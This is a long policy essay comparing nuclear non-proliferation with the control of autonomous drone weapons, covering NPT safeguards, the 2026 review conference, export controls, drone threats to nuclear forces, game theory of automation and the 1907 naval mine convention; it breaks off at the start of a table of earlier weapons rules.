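Pakistan's government may have had less than a minute to judge an incoming Indian missile in May 2025. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) exists partly to stop new pairs of neighbours from getting into that position. It has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined and then left. Those four countries and the five that the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) have all the world's nuclear weapons.

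### A bargain built on scarce material

The five nuclear-weapon states recognised under the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), had all exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They promised not to help anyone else get the bomb and to negotiate towards disarmament. Under Article II, every other member promises not to receive nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them. In return, members get access to civilian nuclear technology. Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, told CyberScoop in *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* that most states go to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for help with things such as radiotherapy and power plants.

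The IAEA also runs the treaty's safeguards. A government declares its nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal it, film it and come back to see whether any has gone missing. This works because the material is the hard part of making a bomb. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, while bombs usually use uranium enriched to about 90%. If the waste from enrichment still contains 0.3%, the natural uranium needed for each kilogram of bomb-grade uranium is:

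**(0.90 − 0.003) / (0.0071 − 0.003) ≈ 219 kilograms**

The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for a bomb. That comes to about 28 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium, which takes some six tonnes of natural uranium to make. More than 5,000 of Iran's oldest type of centrifuge would need about a year to enrich that much. A government can hide a plant of that size for a while, but it can't build one from parts sold in shops.

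Through its safeguards, the IAEA aims to notice within a month if a bomb's worth of unused bomb-grade material has disappeared, which may give other governments time to respond before anyone has a weapon. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War because they were checking the sites Iraq had declared. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol, which lets inspectors look more widely in countries that accept it.

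Iran shows how close an NPT member can get to having bomb-grade uranium. The treaty sets no limit on enrichment, and by June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Enriching uranium to that level takes well over nine-tenths of the work needed to reach bomb grade.

### Does the treaty deserve the credit?

In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

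The rival explanation is that most of the countries that joined didn't want the bomb. Suppose that ten out of 100 states want nuclear weapons. The other 90 all join a treaty that has no effect. Five of the ten join too, for appearances, and all ten start weapons programmes. Every outsider is then seeking the bomb, compared with about 5% of the members, so the treaty looks very effective even though it changed nothing.

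Thirteen earlier statistical studies did not settle whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) reduces proliferation. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six found that membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Few countries have ever tried to build nuclear weapons, and they kept the dates of their efforts secret, so reclassifying a handful of cases can change a result.

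Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address the selection problem in 2016. They estimated from each country's known characteristics how likely it was to ratify the NPT in a given year, then compared members with non-members that were similarly likely to ratify. They put the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

Matching corrects only for differences that researchers can observe, and a government that secretly wants the bomb has strong reason to look like one that doesn't. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledged this but calculated that the hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. Their study is therefore the best statistical evidence that the treaty works, though the direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size.

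Individual cases suggest that the NPT often works alongside other pressures. When South Korea ratified it in 1975, it had a secret weapons programme, and the United States was threatening to withdraw support if the programme continued. The treaty gave the United States a standard to insist on and inspectors to check compliance, but South Korea's leader probably worried more about losing American protection than about breaking the treaty. The treaty can also restrain later leaders. If a new leader wants the bomb after a predecessor has signed, expelling the inspectors would reveal the plan to everyone who might stop it.

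### Fewer pairs of enemies

The NPT contains no rule on alert levels, launch procedures or who may give the order, so the United States and Russia can obey its ban on transferring weapons while keeping their missiles ready to fire within minutes. In the action plan from the treaty's 2010 review conference, the five nuclear-weapon states agreed to discuss readiness. Five years later the De-alerting Group (2015), a group of states that campaigns for lower alert levels, found no progress on lengthening launch decision times. The newer treaty banning nuclear weapons requires any nuclear-armed state that joins to take its weapons off operational status immediately (text reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026), but none has joined.

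The NPT contributes to decision time indirectly, by limiting the number of nuclear states. Any two nuclear states could have false alarms about each other, and *n* states form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Nine states make 36 pairs, and 20 would make 190.

Most of those pairs don't matter. Britain and France don't fear a missile attack from each other, and North Korea has no quarrel with Israel that would lead to a nuclear exchange. If Iran and Saudi Arabia both got the bomb, the number of pairs would rise from 36 to 55, but only a few of the 19 new pairs would be hostile and within range. Those few would be unusually dangerous. A ballistic missile on its lowest-energy path would cover the roughly 1,300 kilometres between Riyadh and Tehran in less than nine minutes.

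India and Pakistan are closer still. New Delhi and Islamabad are roughly 700 kilometres apart, which gives a flight time of a little over six minutes by the same formula. Even by the more optimistic American estimates, detecting an attack, assessing it, sending the order and launching take 12 or 13 minutes. Procedures in South Asia may be simpler, but they would have to take less than half that time to leave leaders even a minute to think. Both countries have traditionally kept many warheads apart from their missiles, so a false alarm in normal times should not force an immediate choice, but it might in a crisis if the warheads were already attached.

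Nuclear weapons have tended to spread from one rival to another. India developed them in large part because China had, and Pakistan did so in large part because of India's programme. Preventing one country from acquiring them may therefore keep a rival from seeking them too.

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued the opposite in 1981, that a gradual spread of nuclear weapons would make wars rarer because neighbours that had them would be afraid to fight. India and Pakistan provide evidence for both views. They fought in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons, and again in 2025, but each time they stopped early. Waltz's argument depends on leaders being able to see what is happening and weigh the consequences, which is hard to do with six minutes of warning.

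### What failed in New York

The NPT's members review it about every five years. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) names the conflict over Iran as the main cause. The final draft included a line that Iran could "never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026) that the United States insisted on criticism of Iran. Iran rejected this and objected that negotiators had cut an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president never put the draft forward.

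Even if the review conference had reached agreement, the text would have done little to give people more time to decide. Negotiators had already dropped wording on no first use, a successor to New START and maintaining human control over nuclear weapons, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Human control should have been one of the easier points, since American and Russian officials had both assured the conference that people control their nuclear forces. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their disagreements, worked together to remove specific commitments from the text. The draft did keep passages on crisis communications and confidence-building measures.

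The conference's failure did not change anyone's legal duties. Members extended the NPT indefinitely in 1995, so it doesn't need renewing, and inspections don't depend on a conference document. Mexico told the closing session that a failed conference should not be confused with a failed treaty. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* endorses this point and notes that most members still carry out their obligations. Kimball (2026) was gloomier in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, describing strong verbal support but weak follow-through.

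Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty may change how much they do beyond their strict obligations. Nobody can make a state accept the additional protocol, and any member can leave the treaty on three months' notice. An Iranian official could reasonably point out that the United States bombed Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, but has not attacked nuclear-armed North Korea. The treaty's next review conference is in 2031.

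### Weapons that anyone can assemble

Non-proliferation works on nuclear weapons because a bomb needs something rare. An autonomous weapon may not.

| | Nuclear bomb | Small drone that picks its own targets |
|---|---|---|
| Essential material | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Camera, small computer, motors, battery, explosive |
| Cost | Usually billions of dollars for a first programme | Hundreds to a few thousand dollars each |
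| Civilian use of the technology | Reactors and fuel plants at known sites | Photography, farming, cars and phones |
| Makers | Nine states | Hundreds of companies in Ukraine alone |
| Visibility | Large plants and test explosions | May look identical to a piloted drone |

In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer (2021) prefers to call this spread "diffusion". He argues that "proliferation" suggests a technology moving outward from one or a few sources, as nuclear weapons did, whereas autonomy spreads in every direction from many sources, some of them commercial. He adds that almost any weapon could be given autonomous functions, and that nobody could tell from the outside how much it depends on a person. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones that look identical may run different software.

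Israel's Harpy, which Sauer calls probably the best example of an existing autonomous weapon, circles over an area and dives on radars without human supervision. In the 1990s, Israel sold it to a small number of countries, including China. When China later sent its Harpys back to Israel for work, the United States pressed Israel not to upgrade them. This was a practical request because Israel was the only supplier. In 2017, China displayed a very similar weapon of its own.

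Most small attack drones in the war in Ukraine carry a video camera and a radio link to a pilot. Jamming often breaks the link just before impact, so engineers have added software that can steer the drone for the last part of the flight. The pilot marks a target, such as a tank, on the screen, and the software tracks that part of the image from frame to frame and steers the drone towards it even if the signal is lost. The analyst Kateryna Bondar reported in March 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

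In July 2025 the American-German company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 drone guidance kits under a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million, or roughly $1,500 each. Drones with these kits do not count as autonomous weapons if a person picks the target. But a drone that can follow a tank already has the camera and computer it would need to search for one. Adding that ability is mostly a matter of software, and free programs that recognise vehicles in video are small enough to send by email.

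Ukraine's military intelligence service said in June 2025 that a new Russian attack drone, the V2U, could search for and choose targets by itself. The claim comes from Russia's enemy, and outsiders don't know how often the drone works without an operator or how often it picks the wrong target. There is less doubt about the computer the Ukrainians recovered, which was an American Nvidia module mounted on a Chinese board, of a kind that companies use in robots and security cameras.

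Weapon designs now also spread in unexpected directions. Russia adopted Iran's cheap long-range Shahed drone. The United States then built a similar one for about $35,000 apiece, sent it to the Middle East in December 2025, and used it against Iran early in 2026. These drones can fly to fixed coordinates, so they need not be autonomous weapons in the strict sense. But they show that a technological lead now does little to prevent designs from being copied in either direction.

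Good autonomous software is harder to copy than a drone's airframe. Software trained on clear pictures of tanks may fail when the tanks are under netting or smoke, and armies with little combat footage will struggle to train anything better. By late 2024 one Ukrainian organisation had collected about two million hours of battlefield video. Ukraine's defence minister said in early 2026 that allies would be able to train their own software on Ukrainian combat data, so the advantage may not stay with a few countries.

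### The choke points that remain

Governments can still restrict some of the parts. Their best-established tool is the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement from 1987 with 35 member countries. Under its strictest rule, members should refuse nearly all exports of missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres.

The rule limited the range of the BrahMos, a fast missile developed by India and Russia, for more than a decade. The two countries kept early versions to about 290 kilometres because Russia belonged to the regime and India did not. India joined in 2016, which lifted the restriction, and they then extended the range.

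The Missile Technology Control Regime's thresholds fit drones badly. A Shahed can fly well over 1,000 kilometres, but its warhead of around 50 kilograms is too light for the strictest category, so each member government decides for itself whether to allow exports of such drones. A small battlefield drone with a range of 20 kilometres is not covered at all. Iran and North Korea are outside the regime, as is China, although it has promised to follow some of the rules. In September 2025 the United States announced that it would treat exports of large drones more like sales of aircraft than of missiles, which makes approval easier.

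Only a handful of companies make advanced chips, so their sale looks easier to control, but weapons can use much less powerful ones. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most powerful chips to China, and it has revised the rules several times since. Those rules concern the chips that developers use to train large AI models. Nvidia's H100, a typical data-centre chip of that period, can do up to about 4,000 trillion simple operations a second. The company's Jetson Orin Nano kit, which it sold for $249 in late 2024, can do up to 67 trillion, about a sixtieth as many, and that is more than enough to recognise vehicles. A limit low enough to cover the kit would also cover many cars, cameras and toys. American sanctions on Russia already cover such modules, but Russia's V2U drone still carried one.

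Specialised sensors are somewhat easier to control. A drone that hunts at night needs a thermal camera, and relatively few factories make the detectors inside. Many of those factories are in China, as are most makers of small drones and their motors. Since September 2023, China has required export licences for some thermal cameras and other drone parts. So there is a real choke point, but one government controls it and can approve exports to friends while refusing them to rivals.

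Controlling munitions may be the best way to keep a small group from acquiring such weapons, because a drone without an explosive is mainly useful as a camera. States make most high-quality warheads and detonators and can guard their stores. Fighters have nonetheless fitted drones with old grenades and rocket warheads, which are plentiful wherever there has been a war. Controls on explosives also don't target autonomy, since they would make piloted drones just as hard to arm as autonomous ones.

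### Armed groups and leading states

Export controls can still keep the most capable weapons away from armed groups. In July 2025, forces allied with Yemen's government said they had seized more than 750 tonnes of Iranian weapons bound for the Houthis, including missiles, warheads, guidance parts and drone engines. Patrols have a chance of finding such a cargo because it is bulky and has to travel by sea. Camera modules and software are harder to intercept, because a few hundred modules would fit in a van and software can be sent electronically.

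Non-proliferation is useful even if it only delays the spread of fast weapons. A group that can attack with ten homemade drones is less dangerous than one with 1,000 that coordinate their movements, and the effort of assembling parts, explosives and trained people may keep it at ten for years. That gives its opponents time to build defences, although it does not give anyone longer to decide once the drones are in the air.

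Export controls restrict what the states that already lead in these weapons can sell, but not what their own forces can use. If the United States and China both stopped selling autonomous weapons, their navies could still deploy them against each other in the Taiwan Strait, where a flash war would do far more harm than most armed groups could. The NPT at least obliges its five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate about their own arsenals, though they have done little recently. The Missile Technology Control Regime imposes no such duty on its members.

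Robert Trager, a political scientist who studies the governance of new technology, told CyberScoop in 2023 that he knew of no case in which major powers had agreed to limit a technology they considered very important to their security and had no military substitute for. The Cold War treaties mostly fit this pattern. When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, both still had submarines and intercontinental missiles. The substitute for an autonomous weapon would be one that a person controls by radio, and jamming is making that less effective each year.

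## How far does nuclear arms control resemble the control of autonomous weapons?

Autonomous weapons are linked to nuclear weapons in two ways, which writers often fail to distinguish. The first link is causal, because drones, sensors and automated decision aids could threaten a country's nuclear forces, or speed up a conventional war until someone uses a nuclear weapon. The second is an analogy, the idea that whatever restrained nuclear weapons might also restrain autonomous ones. Either could hold without the other. For example, if drones could sink missile submarines, governments would have a strong reason to limit drones, but a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might still be the wrong way to do it.

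### From a swarm to a nuclear crisis

In 2017, Altmann and Sauer argued that autonomous weapons would lead to an arms race, because once one leading state deploys them, others can follow cheaply. They also expected that in a crisis, rivals' swarms might patrol close to each other and start a flash war, because a swarm that waited for orders could lose the fight before it fired. As a harmless example of programs reacting to each other, they cite two booksellers' pricing software, which in 2011 pushed the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon up to $23.7 million before one of the sellers stepped in.

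Swarms could also make a deliberate attack more tempting, since they cost little, put no pilots at risk and can come from many directions at once. A very small drone might carry at most a few hundred grams of explosive, too little to damage a missile silo but enough to wreck an antenna, a sensor or an air intake, or to kill a leader. Altmann and Sauer accept that an attacker might have little confidence in disarming a nuclear power this way, but they think the possibility alone would make nuclear-armed rivals more nervous and less trusting.

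Ukraine has since carried out attacks of roughly this kind. In May 2024 its drones damaged a Russian missile-warning radar at Armavir. In June 2025 it smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and launched them at air bases that house nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit, of which perhaps ten were destroyed.

Russia did not respond to either attack with nuclear weapons. This is only partly reassuring, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Russia had no reason to fear that a nuclear strike would follow. Human pilots also played a large part in the attack on the bombers, so it is better evidence about cheap drones than about autonomy. Kimball cites India's 2025 war with Pakistan as a case of autonomous weapons attacking nuclear-related infrastructure. The best-known strike, on Nur Khan air base, is a weak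 example of autonomy because people had chosen the target.

### Could drones find the submarines?

The Arms Control Association, an American campaign group, warned in its *ACA Submission on Autonomous Weapons Systems to the UN Secretary-General* (2024) that enough autonomous drones keeping watch might reveal where a country's mobile missiles and missile submarines are, which it counts on to survive an attack. A government that believed this might put its forces on higher alert in a crisis. Kimball adds that it might also build more weapons.

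Submarines at sea are still very hard to find. An underwater drone that could detect a quiet submarine five kilometres away and moved at five kilometres an hour would search a strip ten kilometres wide, covering 1,200 square kilometres a day. A thousand such drones would need about 17 days to search 20 million square kilometres once, and in that time a submarine moving at ten kilometres an hour could travel 4,000 kilometres. Watching the whole area at once would take about 255,000 drones.

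Stefanick (2025) writes that American missile submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in, and thinks that hunting them would be enormously expensive and might well fail. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) reviewed the technologies that people expect to expose submarines. Only the use of AI to process passive sonar, which listens for the noise a submarine makes, improved detection. Sanchez judged that improvement to be incremental and thought a real threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

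Asia Times reports that Chinese articles credit an AI-aided system with cutting an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI, a British defence think tank, replied that such a system would need many layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on how each target sounds. Those conditions are easiest to meet near a country's own coast. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that China could build extensive underwater sensors within the First Island Chain, the line of islands that runs from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines. That would hamper American attack submarines, but American missile submarines can strike China from far outside the chain. Chinese missile submarines face a harder problem because they must pass between those islands to reach the open Pacific, and the United States and its allies can put sensors there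 too.

To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy every submarine at sea at nearly the same time. If it had an 80% chance of destroying each one, independent of the others, it would have only a 17% chance of destroying a whole fleet of eight. Britain and France each normally keep just one missile submarine on patrol, so the attacker's chance against either country would be 80%. A breakthrough in detection would therefore threaten small nuclear powers long before it threatened the United States.

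Submarines in port are much easier to attack. In December 2025 Ukraine said it had used an underwater drone to strike a Russian submarine at its berth in Novorossiysk. Marine Technology News reports that, if the claim is accurate, this was the first known attack by such a drone inside a defended naval port. The submarine was a Kilo-class boat, which carries no ballistic missiles, but a ballistic-missile submarine in port would be just as easy to find.

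### Missiles on the road

A missile on a truck survives by moving. If the truck drives at 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was photographed half an hour earlier, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. A drone that stays overhead removes that delay by tracking the truck continuously.

In the 1991 Gulf War, American-led forces hunted Iraq's mobile Scud missiles for weeks, but an official American survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. In June 2025, Israel claimed to have put more than half of Iran's launchers out of action in 12 days. Sensors and drones had improved greatly since 1991, but Israel had also broken Iran's air defences and could keep aircraft over the country. No attacker could count on doing that over Russia or China. North Korea has weaker air defences and far less room to hide launchers,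 so its leader has more reason to fear losing them.

These physical limits calm a crisis only if the governments involved believe in them. A government that boasts it can detect submarines anywhere in the ocean could push a rival into raising its alert level, even if the sensors do not work.

### One network for two kinds of war

A conventional war could also turn nuclear because governments often use the same early-warning and communications links for conventional and nuclear forces, which is cheaper and more convenient. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment calls this "entanglement". An enemy might attack those links to win a conventional battle, and the victim might conclude that its nuclear forces were the real target.

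Klare (2023), in *Assessing the Dangers*, fears that automation will link conventional and nuclear command more closely. The Pentagon is building a network called Joint All-Domain Command and Control to collect data from every service and use AI to help commanders respond. General John Hyten, who had led US Strategic Command, said in 2020 that nuclear command would "operate in significant elements" of it, though some parts would have to stay separate. Klare imagines reports from a conventional battle flowing automatically into the nuclear warning system and raising its estimate of the threat. Officers would then order a higher alert, which the other side's software might classify as preparation for an attack.

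This seems a more likely route to nuclear use than a swarm that sinks a fleet of submarines, because it requires only that two armed forces share data widely and fight quickly, with no breakthrough in sensors.

### Putting nuclear forces off limits

Klare's report proposes two agreements as priorities. According to Common Dreams, one would bar cyber and missile attacks on another state's nuclear command systems, and the other would aim to prevent swarm attacks on missile submarines, mobile ICBMs and other second-strike forces. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has also urged governments to protect nuclear command systems.

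India and Pakistan set a modest precedent in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, such as reactors and enrichment plants. They have exchanged lists of these sites every January since 1992, including after their wars. Command posts would be harder to protect this way. A government would hesitate to list its secret bunkers, and it could not list the positions of mobile missiles without giving up the advantage of moving them. An enemy at war will also be reluctant to spare a radar that guides conventional air defences as well as detecting nuclear missiles.

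Altmann and Sauer considered an agreement that would restrict swarms and exclude nuclear weapons as targets. They thought states with autonomous weapons would refuse because they would lose too much military capability. A rule that covered only the targets would restrict their forces less. Navies that plan to hunt missile submarines in wartime would still object, and a promise not to attack them could fail on the first day of a war. Keeping drones away from submarine bases and missile fields in peacetime might be more useful, because the other side could see whether the drones stayed away.

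The Arms Control Association wants people to keep uninterrupted control of any autonomous weapon that might attack nuclear forces. It worries that a drone sent only to watch a missile might attack it after a software error, or that a decision-support program might order an attack by mistake. The rule would guard against such accidents with little military disadvantage. It would do less to reassure the missile's owner, who mainly fears a deliberate attack.

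### Transferable lessons or false equivalence?

Nuclear arms control may offer lessons even where drones pose no threat to nuclear weapons. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that arms control in general depends on whether states want it and whether it is feasible. States want it more when a weapon seems horrible or destabilising and less when it seems useful in battle. By that standard, autonomous weapons look harder to control than nuclear weapons, because leaders can hardly use a nuclear weapon without risking disaster, while an army under fire could every day use drones that find their own targets.

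Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, drew three lessons from nuclear history. The first two are that norms can slow the spread of a weapon once institutions support them, and that organised communities of experts can help bring about agreements. The third is that many military uses of AI will remain prone to accidents, regardless of what governments promise about human control.

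Of the lessons from nuclear arms control, the one about norms applies least well to autonomous weapons. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the stigma against nuclear weapons is only one of several safeguards, and that the difficulty of copying the bomb also helps. A norm against autonomous weapons would have much less support from other safeguards. It would also be harder to enforce by shaming, because everyone would know if a government used a nuclear weapon, but people near a drone strike on a truck can't tell whether an operator or a program chose the target.

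Norms among companies have proved fragile too. Altmann and Sauer were encouraged by firms that wanted nothing to do with "killer robots", and mentioned Google's lack of interest in military robotics. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped the promise in February 2025. Sauer (2016) observed in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* that no country was vigorously defending autonomous weapons. Ten years later, Kimball describes an American administration trying to adopt them faster.

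Experts were one of several influences on nuclear arms control. From 1957, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met at the Pugwash conferences, where their topics included why missile defences might make war more likely. Soviet leaders at first saw nothing wrong with such defences, but in 1972 they signed the ABM Treaty, which limited them.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, want AI researchers to take on a role similar to that of nuclear physicists. They argue that diplomats cannot write enforceable limits until someone can define and measure what a dangerous system might do, and that nobody can yet verify that an advanced model will not choose a catastrophic escalation. Researchers' help is needed, but they have less leverage than nuclear physicists had. Governments could not build a bomb without physicists, whereas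 an army can adapt free vehicle-recognition software without help from any leading laboratory. McNamara adds that AI experts tend to have closer ties to commercial interests than nuclear scientists on government programmes had. Researchers probably have most influence over the large models that contractors are adapting for military headquarters, which are the systems Fujimoto and Benz mostly discuss.

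The paper that makes the nuclear comparison acknowledges that it is imprecise. It uses the comparison partly because the stakes are high and the record of agreements between enemies is long, and partly because AI researchers already find the ideas familiar, which makes the analogy persuasive but not necessarily accurate. The paper identifies a closer match in biological research, where private firms and many small laboratories do work with both civilian and military uses. States have banned biological weapons but have never agreed on a formal system for verifying the ban.

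Maas's point about accidents holds up best. He uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident", which is bound to happen eventually in a system whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave no slack to stop a fault from spreading. The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980 fit this description, and accidents between two automated armies in contact might too.

If a drone attacks the wrong target once in 10,000 flights and an army makes 10,000 flights a day, it should expect about one mistaken attack a day. Each would be far less destructive than a nuclear mistake, and the army would soon have enough cases to correct some of the causes. Nobody can learn about nuclear launches, or about a first clash between rival swarms, from repeated mistakes.

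Maas concludes that assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. This conclusion is justified for an operator who has two seconds and one screen, but it is too sweeping if it covers every kind of control. People caught the NORAD errors because they had several minutes and separate sources of data.

McNamara argues that some lessons transfer, although AI is easier to copy than nuclear weapons, private companies lead its development, and it affects far more of society. The last difference matters less for autonomous weapons, because a treaty could restrict a military practice and leave civilian AI alone. He recommends the Cold War idea of Graduated Reciprocation in Tension Reduction (GRIT), in which one power takes a voluntary step and keeps urging its rivals to match it. The nuclear stand-down of 1991 worked much like this. McNamara suggests that the European Union might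 go first with AI, but the United States and China mainly fear each other, so European restraint would reassure neither. A government would also find it harder to show that it had limited its software than that it had taken bombers off alert.

### Would each side automate anyway?

Whether restraint is possible depends a good deal on what a state gains by automating when its rival does not. Suppose two rivals must each choose between keeping people in charge of attacks and letting machines decide. The table gives the value of each outcome to one of them.

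| | Rival keeps people deciding | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep people deciding** | 3 | 0 |
| **Automate** | 4 or 2 | 1 |

Each side receives a payoff of 3 if both keep people making the decisions, but only 1 if both automate. A side does worst if it keeps people deciding while its rival automates.

If automating alone is worth 4 points, each state does better by automating, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back and 1 instead of 0 if its rival automates. Both therefore automate and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because a state that believes its rival's promise gains by breaking its own. A treaty has to make the expected penalty for cheating larger than the 1 point gained. If inspectors would catch a cheat a quarter of the time, the penalty must be more than 4 points.

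The collapse of the treaty can be a penalty for cheating. Suppose the rivals face the same choice every year, and both automate permanently once cheating is discovered. A government that cheats gains 1 point a year until it is discovered, then loses 2 points every year. If discovery takes one year, the losses outweigh the gain within the next year. If it takes ten, the government stays ahead for almost five more years, and if it expects to fight and win a war before then, it may not care about the later losses.

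If automating alone is worth only 2, a state that trusts its rival prefers to keep people in charge, since 3 beats 2. It still prefers to automate if the rival does. This is an assurance game, and the outcome depends on what each side expects. Let *p* be the chance that the rival keeps people deciding. Keeping people in charge is worth 3*p* on average, and automating is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when:

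**3*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > 1/2**

Each state then needs to be only a little more than 50% confident that the other is holding back. Demonstrations, exchanges of officers and partial inspections might be enough. In this game, talk of an AI arms race lowers each side's confidence and can start one. Restraint is also harder with several rivals. A state that is 80% confident in each of three independent rivals can be only 51% confident that all three are holding back.

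### How to tell which game it is

Armed forces could learn much from exercises in which one side's drones choose their own targets and human operators choose targets for the other side's drones. If the automated side wins far more often and rarely attacks its own forces, the value of automating alone may be 4. If it wins slightly more often but makes many mistakes, the value is closer to 2. Altmann and Sauer note that armed forces already have a reason to keep people involved, because fast automated weapons could destroy many friendly units before anyone could step in.

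The operators in such an exercise should have drones that can steer themselves after a person has picked the target, as some drones in Ukraine can. If most of the advantage comes from steering through jamming, a state may gain little more by also letting the machine pick the target.

A state's conduct is better evidence than its speeches of whether it faces an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. Robert Work's remark in 2016 that the United States might have to reconsider if a rival delegated more to machines fits an assurance game, but a government that meant to automate anyway would have good reason to say the same thing. Spending on jam-resistant radio links between operators and their drones would be stronger evidence of an assurance game, because a government that planned to remove the operators would have less use for the links. If a state with a clear lead removed its operators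 while its rivals kept theirs, that would suggest a prisoner's dilemma.

The answer probably depends on the weapon. A country with secure submarines gains little by automating the decision to launch nuclear missiles, and risks destroying itself by mistake, so even 2 may be too high. Governments can therefore promise human control over nuclear launches without giving up much. Drones that hunt other drones over a battlefield where radio signals are jammed are probably closer to 4, and a similar promise about them would be worth little without a way to catch violators.

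## What do earlier rules on new kinds of weapon show?

A contact mine floats just below the surface of the sea and explodes when a hull touches it. Nobody decides at that moment whether the ship is a proper target. States have had a treaty on these mines since 1907, and it is the closest precedent for a rule on autonomous weapons.

### The one-hour rule

Navies first used sea mines on a large scale in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. According to Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), the mines around Russia's eastern ports caused heavy losses in both fleets and were still damaging merchant ships after the war. The leading naval powers then wanted a ban, especially on mines without anchors. Rising naval powers objected, because a weaker fleet could use mines to hamper its pursuers.

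The Hague Convention of 1907, whose text the U.S. State Department has published, was a compromise. It forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless the mines become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless if they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless if they miss.

A mine that stayed armed for only an hour gave a fleeing warship time to escape and spared fishing boats that might have met it weeks later. In a steady current of one knot, a mine drifts less than two kilometres in an hour, but it could drift more than 1,300 in a month.

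The same time limit would restrain a drone much less. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour could reach any point in an area of about 31,000 square kilometres within the hour, nearly 3,000 times the mine's area. The limit would have to be about 67 seconds to confine the drone to the same area as the mine. A rule for autonomous weapons would therefore need to restrict area as well as time.

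The rest of the convention had many exceptions. It barred mines off an enemy's coast if their "sole object" was to stop commercial shipping, so a navy could avoid the ban by claiming a second purpose. *Convention relative to the laying of automatic submarine contact mines*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, records that Germany and France entered reservations to even this article. Navies had to warn shipping of unwatched minefields only "as soon as military exigencies permit". Countries promised to convert any substandard mines as soon as possible, but the convention set no deadline.

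The convention also applied only if every country in a war had joined it. In a 1914 newspaper article preserved by Papers Past, a New Zealand archive, a lawyer named Higgins pointed out that Russia had never signed. Germany had ratified the convention but could therefore plead that it was not bound.

Germany began laying mines off the Suffolk coast within hours of Britain's entry into the First World War, and one of them sank the cruiser *Amphion* the next day. In 1918 the American and British navies laid about 70,000 mines between Orkney and Norway to trap German submarines. In 1939 Germany introduced magnetic mines, which lay on the seabed and exploded when a steel hull passed overhead. Because they exploded without contact, the wording of a treaty on contact mines did not cover them. In 1945 American bombers dropped about 12,000 mines around Japan in Operation Starvation, mainly to cut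 off its shipping.

Levie (1972) argues in *Mine Warfare and International Law* that both world wars amply showed the 1907 rules to be insufficient. An article from the Naval Submarine League, an American association, calls the rules largely unenforceable but says navies used drifting mines only occasionally in the Second World War. Self-interest may explain this better than the treaty does, because a drifting mine can also sink the ships of the navy that laid it.

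The convention has had some influence since. *The Naval Minefield of Customary International Humanitarian Law* counts 24 mining incidents after 1945. In one of them, in 1984, the United States helped to mine Nicaragua's harbours. Two years later the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken the law by failing to warn shipping, but the United States rejected the judgment.

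### Nine rules and what became of them

| Rule | What it restricted | Timing | Who joined | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon declaration, 1899 | Dropping explosives from balloons, for five years; renewed in 1907 | Before any serious use | Germany, France and Russia stayed out of the renewal | Airships and aeroplanes bombed cities from 1914 |
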